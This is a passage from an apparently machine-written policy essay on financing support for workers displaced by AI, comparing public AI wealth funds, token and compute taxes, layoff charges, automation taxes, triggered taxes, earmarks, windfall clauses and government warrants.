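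An index of chip companies also lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed one of the worst days to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Two months is too short to test a hedge meant to work over years, but the falls show that much of the risk in AI shares has little to do with jobs.

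Large swings in the fund's value matter less if the payout rule smooths them. The Sanders bill would base each year's payout on the fund's average value in that year. If the fund's value were a quarter lower all year, the payout would fall from $350 billion to about $263 billion, and Congress would have to make up the difference or reduce the payments. If the rule instead used the average of that year and the previous four, the payout would fall only to about $333 billion.

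A government that kept paying a fixed sum would have to sell more shares when prices were low. If a $3 trillion fund lost 40 percent of its value, a payout of $150 billion a year would be 8.3 percent of what remained. At a steady return of 5 percent after that, the fund would run out in about 19 years. A timing gap of five or six years would end before then, so forced selling is mainly a danger if the shortfall is permanent or the fund starts small.

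### Objections to public ownership

Critics of the Sanders bill describe it as expropriation. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026), objects that it seizes property and creates a new regulatory regime for the technology industry. (Sanders's estimate is about $1,000 a year. Paying that much each month would cost about $4 trillion a year.)

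Supporters reply that governments may collect taxes in forms other than cash. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, published by a network of legal scholars on the left, cites a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The precedent supports payment in kind, but Maryland took only a tenth of the shells, and shells don't come with voting rights as company shares do. A harder legal question is whether a tax on half a company's shares is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. To avoid that label, the bill describes the tax as an excise on AI activity. Courts could take years to decide, and workers would need support in the meantime. A voluntary transfer like the one OpenAI discussed avoids the legal dispute, but the amounts are small.

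An essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford University, argues that AI's value, unlike oil's, depends on continued innovation. Founders and investors can go elsewhere to avoid a tax, while oil stays in the ground. Besides existing shares, the Sanders bill would tax new companies once they passed $200 million in AI sales, and any new shares that taxed companies issued. The usual reply, that a one-time tax on existing shares cannot discourage investments people have already made, therefore does not fit this proposal.

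A company might be worth $100 billion after the first tax, with the fund and private shareholders each owning half. If it raises $10 billion from new investors, it is then worth $110 billion. The fund must still own half, or $55 billion, and the new investors expect shares worth the $10 billion they paid. That leaves the original private shareholders with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares, and heavily indebted companies are more likely to fail in a downturn. Exempting shares sold for cash would remove this effect, but the fund's stake would then shrink over time.

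The dilution would also hurt ordinary savers who own AI shares. Someone with $10,000 of these shares in a retirement account would lose about $5,000 and, if the fund paid out in full, receive about $1,000 a year. Most households own few shares or none, so they would come out ahead.

Valuing the shares is less of a problem than for a wealth tax, because a fund can take half of a company's shares without knowing what they are worth. Their value matters only when the payout rule applies. For unlisted companies, the Sanders bill lets the Treasury use the latest sale price or an appraisal. Either figure can be far above what the whole stake would sell for, so the fund could be committed to paying out money that the shares never produce.

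Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that had come to rely on the payments would lose income, as would any programme that Congress had funded from them.

Ownership also gives a government a conflict of interest. Axios notes that a stake in OpenAI would give Washington a vested interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. The talks became public days after the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. A subheading to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

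Sanders intends the fund partly as a means of control. A seven-member commission would vote its shares and could oppose decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. Preventing those losses would reduce the need for income support, but it would also make the fund less valuable, because its shares are worth more the more work AI takes over. The bill would let the fund's board representatives put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, even if that reduced the fund's income.

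A government that wanted only the money could hold non-voting shares or have an independent manager run its holdings. The Hoover essay praises Canada's public pension investor, whose professional board follows rules that politicians cannot easily change. It adds that Norway's fund, despite its strong reputation, faces political disputes over which companies to exclude.

Dynan and colleagues see ownership as more durable than taxes, because a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while giving up a stake would face larger political and legal obstacles. Two past cases give some reason to doubt this. In 1983 Sweden's parliament created funds that bought company shares with money from a profits tax and a payroll charge, and a new government abolished them within a decade. The Hoover essay describes an American case, in which the 1935 Social Security law planned for a large reserve and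 Congress largely abandoned the plan within four years.

### Would a flat dividend reach displaced workers?

A flat dividend would reach displaced workers but give each of them very little. Under the Sanders plan, the claims processor who lost a $78,000 salary would receive about $1,000 a year, the same as a colleague who kept the job. The 3 million displaced people in the example would together receive about $3 billion of the $350 billion payout, less than 1 percent. Giving each of them $30,000 would cost $90 billion, about a quarter of the payout, and leave $260 billion for everyone else. The bill would allow this because it leaves Congress to decide how to divide the money between direct payments and other uses, such as health care and housing.

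Equal payments reach graduates who never found a first job, require no proof that AI caused a layoff, and continue when recipients take work.

Alaska's dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, does not appear to discourage work overall. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents' local spending created jobs, which offset any tendency to work less. Because the dividend is so small, the result is weak evidence about support of $30,000.

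Another option is individual accounts. Dynan and colleagues describe personal claims on a fund that people could redeem in old age or after certain life events, which could include losing a job. Whether an account helped during the gap would depend on its design. Axios reports that the OpenAI shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Families cannot withdraw that money until the year the child turns 18, so a displaced parent could not use it.

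## Could governments collect the revenue earlier?

A wealth fund can pay out only after the government has something to put in it. Congress could instead tax firms when they buy AI or lay off staff, rather than years later when they report a profit, and the government would have to borrow that much less.

### Taxes on the use of AI

AI companies bill many customers by the *token*, a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. A *token tax* is a charge on those bills. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes it as a percentage surcharge. An insurer that replaces its claims processors with AI starts paying for tokens in the first month, so the tax brings in money even if the AI company is losing money and the insurer has deducted the full cost of its new equipment from its taxable income.

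*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several American proposals. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a fixed federal charge per token, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the idea of a 3 percent levy on revenue from model use. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, wants a surcharge of about 10 percent. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he proposes reserving the money for displaced workers and letting Congress decide later how to spend it, because nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs.

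Taxing present sales would not raise much. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is a pace of $68 billion a year. The table shows how much the two percentage rates would raise, in billions of dollars a year, if the tax did not reduce sales.

| AI sales subject to the tax | At 3 percent | At 10 percent |
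|---|---|---|
| 68 (Anthropic's present pace) | 2 | 6.8 |
| 200 (hypothetical) | 6 | 20 |
| 1,500 (hypothetical) | 45 | 150 |

A 10 percent tax would need AI sales of $1.5 trillion a year to cover the $150 billion a year in the $600 billion example. That is about 22 times Anthropic's present pace. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so that total is more attainable than it looks, but the growth has slowed.

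Weinberg chose 10 percent because it roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes. However, the token tax applies to the price of the AI, which may be far below the wage it replaces. If the insurer pays $10,000 a year for software that does the claims processor's job, the tax raises $1,000, compared with about $20,300 in federal payroll and income tax from the job.

Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes on consumer products such as chatbots but would exempt sales to businesses, including the AI the insurer buys. Irwin and colleagues agree. Without the exemption, a software company would pay tax on the AI it uses and pass the cost to the insurer, which would also pay tax on its own AI, so the tax would build up along the supply chain. The exemption is sound tax design, but it removes the link between the tax and job losses, because most of the AI that replaces office workers is sold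 by one business to another. If households made up a fifth of Anthropic's sales, a 10 percent tax on those sales would raise only about $1.4 billion a year.

A *compute tax* charges firms for the chips they buy or for the number of calculations those chips perform. It would bring in money even earlier, while companies are still building data centers. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson), cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that a few large American companies will invest $581 billion in 2026. A 5 percent tax on that sum would raise about $29 billion, but the revenue would fall when the building boom ended, perhaps just as support costs peaked. Irwin and colleagues judge a tax on calculations to be as easy to audit as a token tax but more likely to hold back innovation.

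Who bears these taxes depends on competition. If AI companies sell at cost, their customers pay the whole tax. A company with few rivals would probably absorb part of it, because passing on all of it would drive away too many buyers.

### Avoidance and foreign AI

Wossnig reports four objections that Dave Friedman made to Cuban's plan. Tokens are accounting units and don't measure work or value. Each provider defines its own tokens, so it could count fewer of them for the same work. Prices per token have also fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a charge of $1 per million tokens would go from 10 percent of a $10 price to twenty times a 5-cent price in one year. Finally, a tax on American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones.

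A percentage surcharge solves the counting and price problems because it is based on the bill instead of the number of tokens. It is a sales tax on AI services, so its revenue falls with prices unless use grows enough to offset the drop. Firms could still avoid it by running a free model on their own computers, since there would be no bill to tax. A software company could also include AI in a general subscription without pricing it separately.

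Companies might also misreport how many tokens they sell. Irwin and colleagues would require cloud companies, which rent computing power to AI developers, to check the reported counts. If outside checks failed, the tax would be based on average use for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model itself. Some AI developers, such as Google, own their data centres, so they would be checking their own counts.

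A country that imports its AI has a different problem, because in Wossnig's model most of the lasting profit from AI leaves the country as licence fees to a foreign owner. Corporate, robot, compute and token taxes largely miss that profit, but a tax on the foreign company's local sales, or one withheld from the licence fees, does reach it. Irwin and colleagues are more hopeful about token taxes because they would collect the tax where customers use the AI. The two positions are close in practice, since a token tax on an American company's sales to Danish customers would work much like a digital services tax, which some countries already charge on large technology companies' local revenue. The United States has fought those taxes hard, and Canada dropped its own in June 2025 to restart trade talks with Washington.

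### Consumption now, AI capital later

Korinek and Lockwood oppose compute taxes for now. They compare taxing AI infrastructure today to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and they divide the future into two stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over work, but people still buy most of what the economy produces. A tax on what they buy raises money without making machines more expensive. In the second stage, which is hypothetical, AI systems run companies by themselves and spend most of the surplus on more data centres and power plants. Little of it would appear as wages, household spending or profit, so today's taxes would collect little. Governments would have to tax the AI systems' accumulation of resources directly. The best rate would depend on how willing people are to wait to consume, presumably because patient people would let the stock grow for longer before drawing on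 it.

A timing gap falls in the first stage, and a broad consumption tax would suit it well. Americans spend roughly $21 trillion a year on consumption. A new federal tax of about 1.4 percent on half of that would raise $150 billion, the full yearly cost in the example. A displaced person living on $30,000 of support would pay about $210 of it in tax. To protect poorer households, Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each household's income minus its net saving, at rates that rise with that amount. They also think governments could tax digital services more heavily than most goods, because those sales are easy to monitor.

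The main obstacle in the United States is that it has no federal sales tax or VAT, and setting one up would probably take a couple of years. A country that already has a VAT can change its rate much faster. Germany announced a temporary rate cut in June 2020 and applied it from 1 July.

### Ending expensing for AI data centres

Expensing is the largest reason that tax on AI investment arrives late, and two Senate Democrats want to end it for AI data centres. Senator Mark Warner's bill, introduced in July 2026, would deny expensing for property in any data centre where AI accounts for at least 20 percent of use. Buildings with one of the top two ratings under LEED, a standard for energy and environmental performance, would still qualify.

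Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. The table compares their yearly figures, in billions of dollars, with those in the example, assuming the displacement begins in 2027.

| Year | Revenue from the Warner bill | Shortfall in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6.9 | 150 |
| 2028 | 6.4 | 150 |
| 2029 | 6.3 | 150 |
| 2030 | 6.4 | 100 |
| 2031 | 3.7 | 50 |
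| 2032 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2033 to 2036 | −1.6 | Surplus of 500 |

The bill would cover about 5 percent of the gap in the first five years. Its revenue over ten years would pay for about ten weeks of the example's $150 billion annual cost.

Lautz and colleagues object that the bill mostly brings the same tax forward and raises little in the long run. That timing would help a government that has to fund income support before automation tax revenue arrives, because it would get the money when it is short and return it to the companies when it has a surplus. In effect, the companies would lend the government up to $32 billion without interest. At a 4 percent interest rate, that would save the government about $10 billion over the decade.

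The sum is small mainly because the bill covers so little investment. Lautz and colleagues assume that it would affect $65 billion of spending in 2027, since many data centres would fall below the AI threshold and some would earn the LEED rating. The ten-year revenue ranges from $17.5 billion to $46.5 billion, depending on those assumptions. If the bill applied to the $581 billion of investment that Goldman Sachs expects, the same ratio of revenue to spending would give about $62 billion in the first year. That is a generous upper limit, because some of that investment goes on land and buildings that do not qualify for expensing.

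Senator Ron Wyden's plan, published in August, would also end expensing for new data centres and tax their operators' gross receipts (total sales before costs). A gross receipts tax brings in money from the first sale, but it falls hardest on firms with thin margins. At a rate of 4 percent, a company with a 10 percent profit margin would lose 40 percent of its profit, and one with a 2 percent margin would owe twice its profit. Wyden has said only that the rate would be in the "low single digits".

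Lautz and colleagues warn that both plans could drive data centres abroad, but they estimate that Warner's plan would leave the economy less than 0.05 percent smaller in the long run. After allowing for that loss, they lower their estimate of the plan's ten-year revenue to $18.2 billion.

### Insurance premiums paid in advance

Governments could also collect money before the layoffs by charging premiums for insurance against them. In October 2026 Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* set out the costs of insuring workers against disruption from AI. Two decades earlier, Litan and the economists Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren had proposed a similar plan in Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*. It would have paid displaced workers half of the drop in their earnings when they took a lower-paid job, up to $10,000 a year for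 two years. They estimated it would cost roughly $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker.

A premium that low would cover only an ordinary number of claims. $3.5 billion pays 350,000 people $10,000 each. If the 3 million people in the example all found worse-paid jobs and drew the maximum, the cost would be $30 billion a year, or more than $200 per worker.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance that would include freelancers. Companies that use AI heavily would pay more, and people who earned over $400,000 within five years of receiving benefits would repay part of them. Few claimants would earn that much, so the repayments would raise little.

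In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes a plan that does not depend on knowing whether the job losses are temporary. It would extend unemployment benefits and add retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, with an income guarantee as a second tier if joblessness became large and lasting. The second tier would cost more, and a premium set to fund the first would not cover it.

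All such schemes need time to build a reserve. The table shows the yearly premiums that would build the example's $530 billion fund before the layoffs, assuming the fund earned 5 percent a year and a labour force of 170 million paid in.

| Years of saving before the shock | Premiums a year (billions of dollars) | Per worker a year (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 168 | 990 |
| 5 | 96 | 560 |
| 10 | 42 | 250 |
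| 20 | 16 | 95 |

If Congress chose the ten-year plan and the layoffs came after two years, the fund would hold about $86 billion, enough for seven months. Ordinary insurance can cope with an early claim because most members are still paying when a few need help. But automation could displace millions of members at once, and they would stop paying premiums as they started to claim. AI Frontiers points out that recessions already drain social insurance funds in this way. If Congress then raised premiums on the remaining wages, workers would become more expensive relative to software.

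The economist Robin Hanson argues on the blog Overcoming Bias that people need to arrange insurance well before the risk becomes obvious, and that now may be a good time because most investors still think mass automation is remote. However, the insurance he suggests would pay out if labour force participation fell from above 35 percent to below 10 percent within ten years. The 3 million displaced workers in the example, about 2 percent of the labour force, would be far too few to trigger a payment.

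### Charging firms for layoffs

A tax on layoffs needs no reserve, because the firm pays when the worker needs the money. In the basic model of Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole's *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection* (2008), the state pays unemployment benefits and charges each firm the full cost of the benefits its layoffs cause. Firms then dismiss a worker only if the saving is greater than that cost. Blanchard and Tirole would set the tax lower where firms are too short of cash to pay it.

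The New Jersey insurer would owe $23,400 for the claims processor's 26 weeks of benefits. It saves about $84,000 a year, so it would recover the tax in a little over three months and would probably still make the layoff. Across the example's 3 million layoffs, a charge of $30,000 each would raise $90 billion at once, which is the full cost of the first year's support. Covering five years of support would take a charge of $150,000 per layoff, almost two years of the insurer's savings.

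American unemployment insurance already does this to a limited extent, through an employer tax that rises after layoffs. A column in The Japan Times (2023) explains that officials designed the tax this way in the 1930s to discourage layoffs. However, a firm pays less of it the more completely it automates.

A full charge would remove that perverse effect but create others. Employers would hesitate to hire people they might later have to dismiss, which would hurt the young workers who already seem to be losing entry-level jobs. Employers could also avoid the charge by cutting staff through not replacing people who leave. A new insurer that used AI from the start would have nobody to lay off, while an older rival that lost customers to it would owe the charge on every dismissal.

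### Would slower automation help?

Some economists recommend a temporary tax on automation, mainly to slow it down so that fewer people need support at the same time. Three models support such a tax for different reasons.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) assume no market failure. Automation and workers' moves between jobs are efficient in their model, but automation makes income less equal, and the government will give up some output for more equality. Income tax alone does this imperfectly. A robot tax helps routine workers specifically, by keeping up demand for their labour. The best robot tax is positive while today's routine workers are in the labour force and falls to zero once they have retired.

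Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, identify a market failure in credit. Displaced workers may expect to earn a decent wage again in a few years but cannot borrow against it to live on now. Firms deciding when to automate compare costs and profits at the market interest rate and ignore that automating cuts workers' pay just when they most need it. Automation therefore happens faster than is efficient, even if the government doesn't care about equality.

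Beraja and Zorzi matched their model to the wages of American occupations since 1980. In the model, the best tax on automation investment starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent.

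In Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, the failure is that workers have no insurance against the disruption and the government cannot direct aid only to them. Each kind of job is an "island", and people leave a disrupted island slowly. For routine jobs Lehr and Restrepo estimate a rate of 2.7 percent a year, so about three-quarters of the workers are still there after ten years. In simpler letters than theirs, the wage on such an island is:

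*wage* = *m* × (1 + *t*)

Workers who stay in a job that a machine could do can earn no more than the machine costs, so a 10 percent tax on the machine raises their pay by 10 percent. For the automation of routine jobs, the best tax would have been 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1 percent by 2020 in the quickest case. It would have turned a loss of 1 to 3 percent for the affected workers into no loss or a small gain.

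They ran the same calculation for Chinese imports and found that the best tax in the 1990s would have been 5 to 10 percent. It would have helped much less, reducing the affected workers' loss from between 9.5 and 12 percent to a little under 9 percent.

### What a slower pace would cost

Lehr and Restrepo explain why a small tax on automation does little damage to output. Suppose a machine does a job for $80,000 that costs $84,000 with a worker. A 10 percent tax raises the machine's cost to $88,000, so the firm keeps the worker and the economy loses only the $4,000 saving. Where the machine is far cheaper, the firm automates anyway and the tax only moves money to the government. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo make a related argument for an automation tax, on the grounds that the least valuable automation adds little to productivity but still displaces workers. Slowing the technology itself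 would do much more damage, because the economy would lose the savings on every task. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slowing the change in the cases of routine jobs and Chinese imports.

The same reasoning shows why a modest tax may do little about AI. If software does the claims processor's job for $10,000 a year, a 10 percent tax raises the price to $11,000, and the insurer still switches unless the worker's wage falls to that level. The tax would also barely delay adoption if AI keeps getting cheaper. With prices falling two-hundredfold a year, as Friedman calculates, a 10 percent tax gives the worker about one more week before software becomes cheaper. With prices falling tenfold a year, it gives about two weeks. Beraja and Zorzi's tax works in a model where automation is much slower, taking decades.

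The benefit to each worker is also small next to the support they might need. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to pay the average automated worker about $20,000 to match the tax's benefit, which is eight months of support at the example's $30,000 a year. For 3 million people, that comes to $60 billion. They correctly describe such payments as costly compared with the budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, but the total is only a tenth of the $600 billion gap.

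Unlike these models, Korinek and Lockwood would leave automation untaxed now and perhaps tax AI capital later. The disagreement depends on whether the government can get money to displaced workers. Beraja and Zorzi say that large enough transfers could in principle solve the problem without a tax on automation. Lehr and Restrepo say the same of aid directed to workers on the disrupted islands, although they still favour a tax if the government can only expand general programmes. A government therefore has less reason to slow automation if it can pay for good income support.

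Governments have tried only mild measures so far. South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, and Nevada put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles, according to Beraja and Zorzi.

Firms might also move the automated work abroad, which they cannot do in Lehr and Restrepo's model. If the United States taxed an insurer's own AI, the insurer could hire a company in Ireland to process claims with the same software. The US government would then lose both the wage taxes and the automation tax, and the Irish company would book the profit. A VAT avoids this problem by taxing imported services at the same rate as domestic ones. An automation tax could do the same, but inspectors would have to work out how much of the Irish company's service came from software rather than people.

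## Can future automation revenue be committed in advance?

The early taxes now before Congress would cover only a small part of the gap, so most of the money for income support would have to come from later profits. A government that borrows against those profits relies on a future Congress to tax them. By then, the firms and shareholders that gained from automation will have a strong reason to resist, and their wealth may have given them more political power. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, in which people accept a promise while its cost is distant but want to break it when payment is due.

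Congress has committed future tax revenue before. The 2010 health care law included a tax on expensive employer health plans, due to start in 2018. Congress postponed the tax twice and repealed it in December 2019, before it raised any revenue, while the insurance subsidies in the same law continued. International tax agreements can weaken too. More than 140 countries backed a reform that included a 15 percent minimum tax on large multinationals, and the OECD expected that tax to raise $155 billion to $190 billion a year. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, the minimum tax will now go ahead but will not apply to American companies. Dynan and colleagues warn that if governments wait for proof that capital owners receive most of the gains, some policies may no longer be possible.

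The table compares five kinds of pre-committed revenue claim, which fix the payment before the income exists.

| Claim | Who owes the money | When it pays | Who can cancel it | Can it raise cash today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax with a trigger | Firms named in the law | When an indicator crosses a set level | Congress, by ordinary law | Hardly any |
| Earmarked tax | Whoever pays the tax | As the tax comes in | Congress, by ordinary law | Yes, if the law pledges the tax to lenders |
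| Windfall clause | AI companies that sign | When a company's profits pass 0.1 percent of world output | The parties to the contract | Very little |
| Warrant | The company's other shareholders | When the share price is above a fixed price | Only the holder | Yes, by selling it |
| Revenue sold to investors | Whoever owed the government | The government is paid at once, investors later | Neither side, without compensation | Yes |

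### Triggers in law

Dynan and colleagues suggest two triggers. Help for displaced workers could begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, and the government could start buying shares if capital's share of income rose above a set level. If a tax with a trigger were already law, opponents could no longer stop it just by blocking a bill. They would have to get a repeal through both houses of Congress and past the president.

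Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a tax of this kind in August 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would owe 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and that both rates would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as house building and child care, not for cash support. Simpler token taxes miss firms that run free models on their own computers, but this bill would tax those firms if they used the models to cut workforce costs.

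In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the computer scientist Serena Booth defends the design as a hedge, arguing that the tax will raise little if AI companies are wrong about mass job losses, and that the plan will already exist if they are right. Her argument holds only if the chosen indicator picks up the job losses.

According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill-tracking service's summary, the indicator is the U-4 rate, and the tax rates start to rise when it passes 5 percent. U-4 counts the officially unemployed plus people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them. It leaves out those who have not looked within the past year, so it would miss many long-term displaced workers. After the China shock, only about a quarter of the people who lost jobs counted as unemployed.

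That fraction could decide whether a trigger works. If unemployment starts at 4.5 percent and all 3 million displaced people in the $600 billion example look for work, the rate rises to about 6.3 percent. If only a quarter of them do, it rises to about 5 percent. Two other proposals show how much this matters:

- Senator Brian Schatz plans a bill that would start an automatic government response if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). It would respond in the first case, after six months, and never in the second.
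- The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would switch on extended unemployment benefits when the three-month average rate was at least half a point above its recent low. It would respond in the first case and might just do so in the second, but only if the job losses came quickly.

Unemployment figures come out about a week after each month ends, so most of the delay comes from the averaging periods, which exist to prevent false alarms. Data on the capital share are slower and less precise. Statisticians first publish corporate profits about two months after each quarter and revise them for years. The displacement in the example would move the labour share by only about 0.7 points, which is hard to tell from ordinary fluctuation. A trigger that bought shares once the capital share had risen would probably buy too late, since investors would already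 have pushed up the price.

The economist Claudia Sahm devised a rule much like the Senate bill's to start stimulus payments in recessions. It signaled a recession in August 2024, but none followed. The harm from a false signal depends on what it triggers. Extra unemployment benefits in an ordinary recession do little harm, because people need them whatever caused the layoffs. A higher AI tax in a recession that AI did not cause would hit companies when their customers were cutting back. The Casar bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which guards against this error but gives companies an official to lobby.

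Some triggers also switch off too early. In 2012 many states lost extended benefits while long-term unemployment was still high, because the law required a state's unemployment rate to be higher than in earlier years, and rates had stopped rising. If automation tax revenue arrived five years after the job losses, a similar trigger could start support in year one and stop it in year three.

A government could instead decide when the emergency has begun. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes letting people in countries with high household savings withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early, but only after the government announces a prolonged unemployment event. This avoids the risk of choosing a bad numerical trigger, but a government that found the announcement embarrassing could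 refuse to make it.

Congress can suspend or repeal even a well-designed trigger. A 1997 law required automatic cuts to doctors' Medicare fees whenever spending grew too fast, but Congress blocked the cuts 17 times and repealed the requirement in 2015. Like doctors, AI companies would be a small, well-organised group facing a large loss. Lenders would probably advance little against a tax that might never take effect.

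### Earmarked taxes and trust funds

American laws usually earmark a tax through a trust fund. Most of these funds are accounts that record how much a tax has brought in and how much the programme has spent, rather than pools of savings. The Casar bill would put all its tax receipts into a trust fund.

An earmark gives a programme defenders who notice when someone diverts its money. The strongest case is Social Security, whose benefits Americans see as earned. Dynan and colleagues point out that this view protects it more than other programmes. The protection is political rather than legal. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that paying payroll taxes does not give workers a property right to future benefits, because Congress had kept the power to change the law.

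Earmarks also fail when the tax raises less than the cost. Federal fuel taxes are supposed to pay for highways, but Congress has not raised the petrol tax since 1993, and since 2008 it has moved about $275 billion of general revenue into the highway fund. The coal tax that funds benefits for miners with black lung disease also fell short. An AI tax might instead raise too much. If new revenue in the $600 billion example kept rising by $50 billion a year, it would reach $450 billion in year twelve, when support and lost tax would cost $150 billion. A strict earmark would then reserve three times what was needed while other services lacked money.

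An earmark also does not guarantee more money for the purpose. If a new tax raises $10 billion for displaced workers and Congress cuts their existing programmes by $10 billion, the workers gain nothing. Earmarking a tax does not make its revenue arrive sooner either. Congress authorised two trust funds for Trade Adjustment Assistance, but they never received the import revenue meant for them.

A government can raise cash early by issuing bonds and pledging an earmarked tax to repay them, as cities often do with sales taxes. If it later repeals the tax, bondholders can sue over the broken pledge, a remedy displaced workers usually lack when their benefits are cut. Congress would therefore find it harder to cancel an AI tax that repaid bonds than one that only funded benefits.

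### The windfall clause

Most claims on future automation revenue need a legislative majority, but a windfall clause needs only a company's consent. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, before any company has a serious chance of earning such profits. The share rises in bands, like an income tax, and the bands depend on the size of the world economy. The table converts the bands to dollars, assuming world output of $120 trillion a year.

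| Company's annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share of profit in this band owed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Up to $120 billion | None |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | Above $12 trillion | 50 percent |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent of the last $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion that year.

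Companies would owe nothing under the clause in the early years of a timing gap. Anthropic's annualized sales of about $68 billion are little more than half the profit at which payments begin. To cover the $90 billion a year of support in the example, a single company would have to make about $1.6 trillion a year in profit. If two companies each made half that profit, they would owe less than $14 billion between them, because neither would reach the 20 percent band. Displacement could therefore be very large without triggering much payment if many companies shared the profits.

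Signing the promise costs a company little for the same reason. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1 percent chance of such profits by 2060, the present cost is about $649 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. An investor who accepted those odds would pay at most $649 million for the right to the money, which is about 0.1 percent of the $600 billion gap.

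O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law probably allows such a promise, because courts judge a decision by what it was expected to cost when the directors made it. Enforcing it is harder. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, objects that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to keep them below a threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues share this worry and admit that the clause alone cannot stop a firm from deliberately breaking its commitments.

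The money would not necessarily go to a government either, because the clause describes donations for the common good. A finance ministry therefore could not rely on a share. But a windfall clause might be one of the few ways for a country like Denmark to receive some of an American AI company's profit, most of which Danish taxes would miss.

### Warrants on company shares

A *warrant* is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a certain date. Share prices are harder to hide than profits. The holder's gain is:

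*payoff* = *n* × (*s* − *k*), or zero if *s* is below *k*

Here *n* is the number of shares, *s* is the share price when the holder uses the warrant, and *k* is the strike price. For example, a company with a billion shares at $100 each might give the government warrants on 50 million shares at a strike price of $100. The table compares the warrants' payoff with the value of 50 million shares given outright, in billions of dollars. The figures leave out the slight fall in the share price when the company issues new shares.

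| Share price later | Warrants | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0 | 3 |
| $100 | 0 | 5 |
| $200 | 5 | 10 |
| $400 | 15 | 20 |
| $1,000 | 45 | 50 |

The warrants pay nothing unless the company does well, so a company may accept them more readily than a compulsory transfer of shares. But they still have substantial value. By the standard option-pricing formula, a ten-year warrant in this example is worth about $59 a share if the share price typically moves 40 percent a year and the interest rate is 4.5 percent. The government could sell its warrants immediately for around $3 billion.

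Early stock options can produce very large gains. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for a gain of more than $5.3 billion. The strike price was six cents, so the options were close to a gift of shares. The example is also a selected success, because options in companies that failed get less attention.

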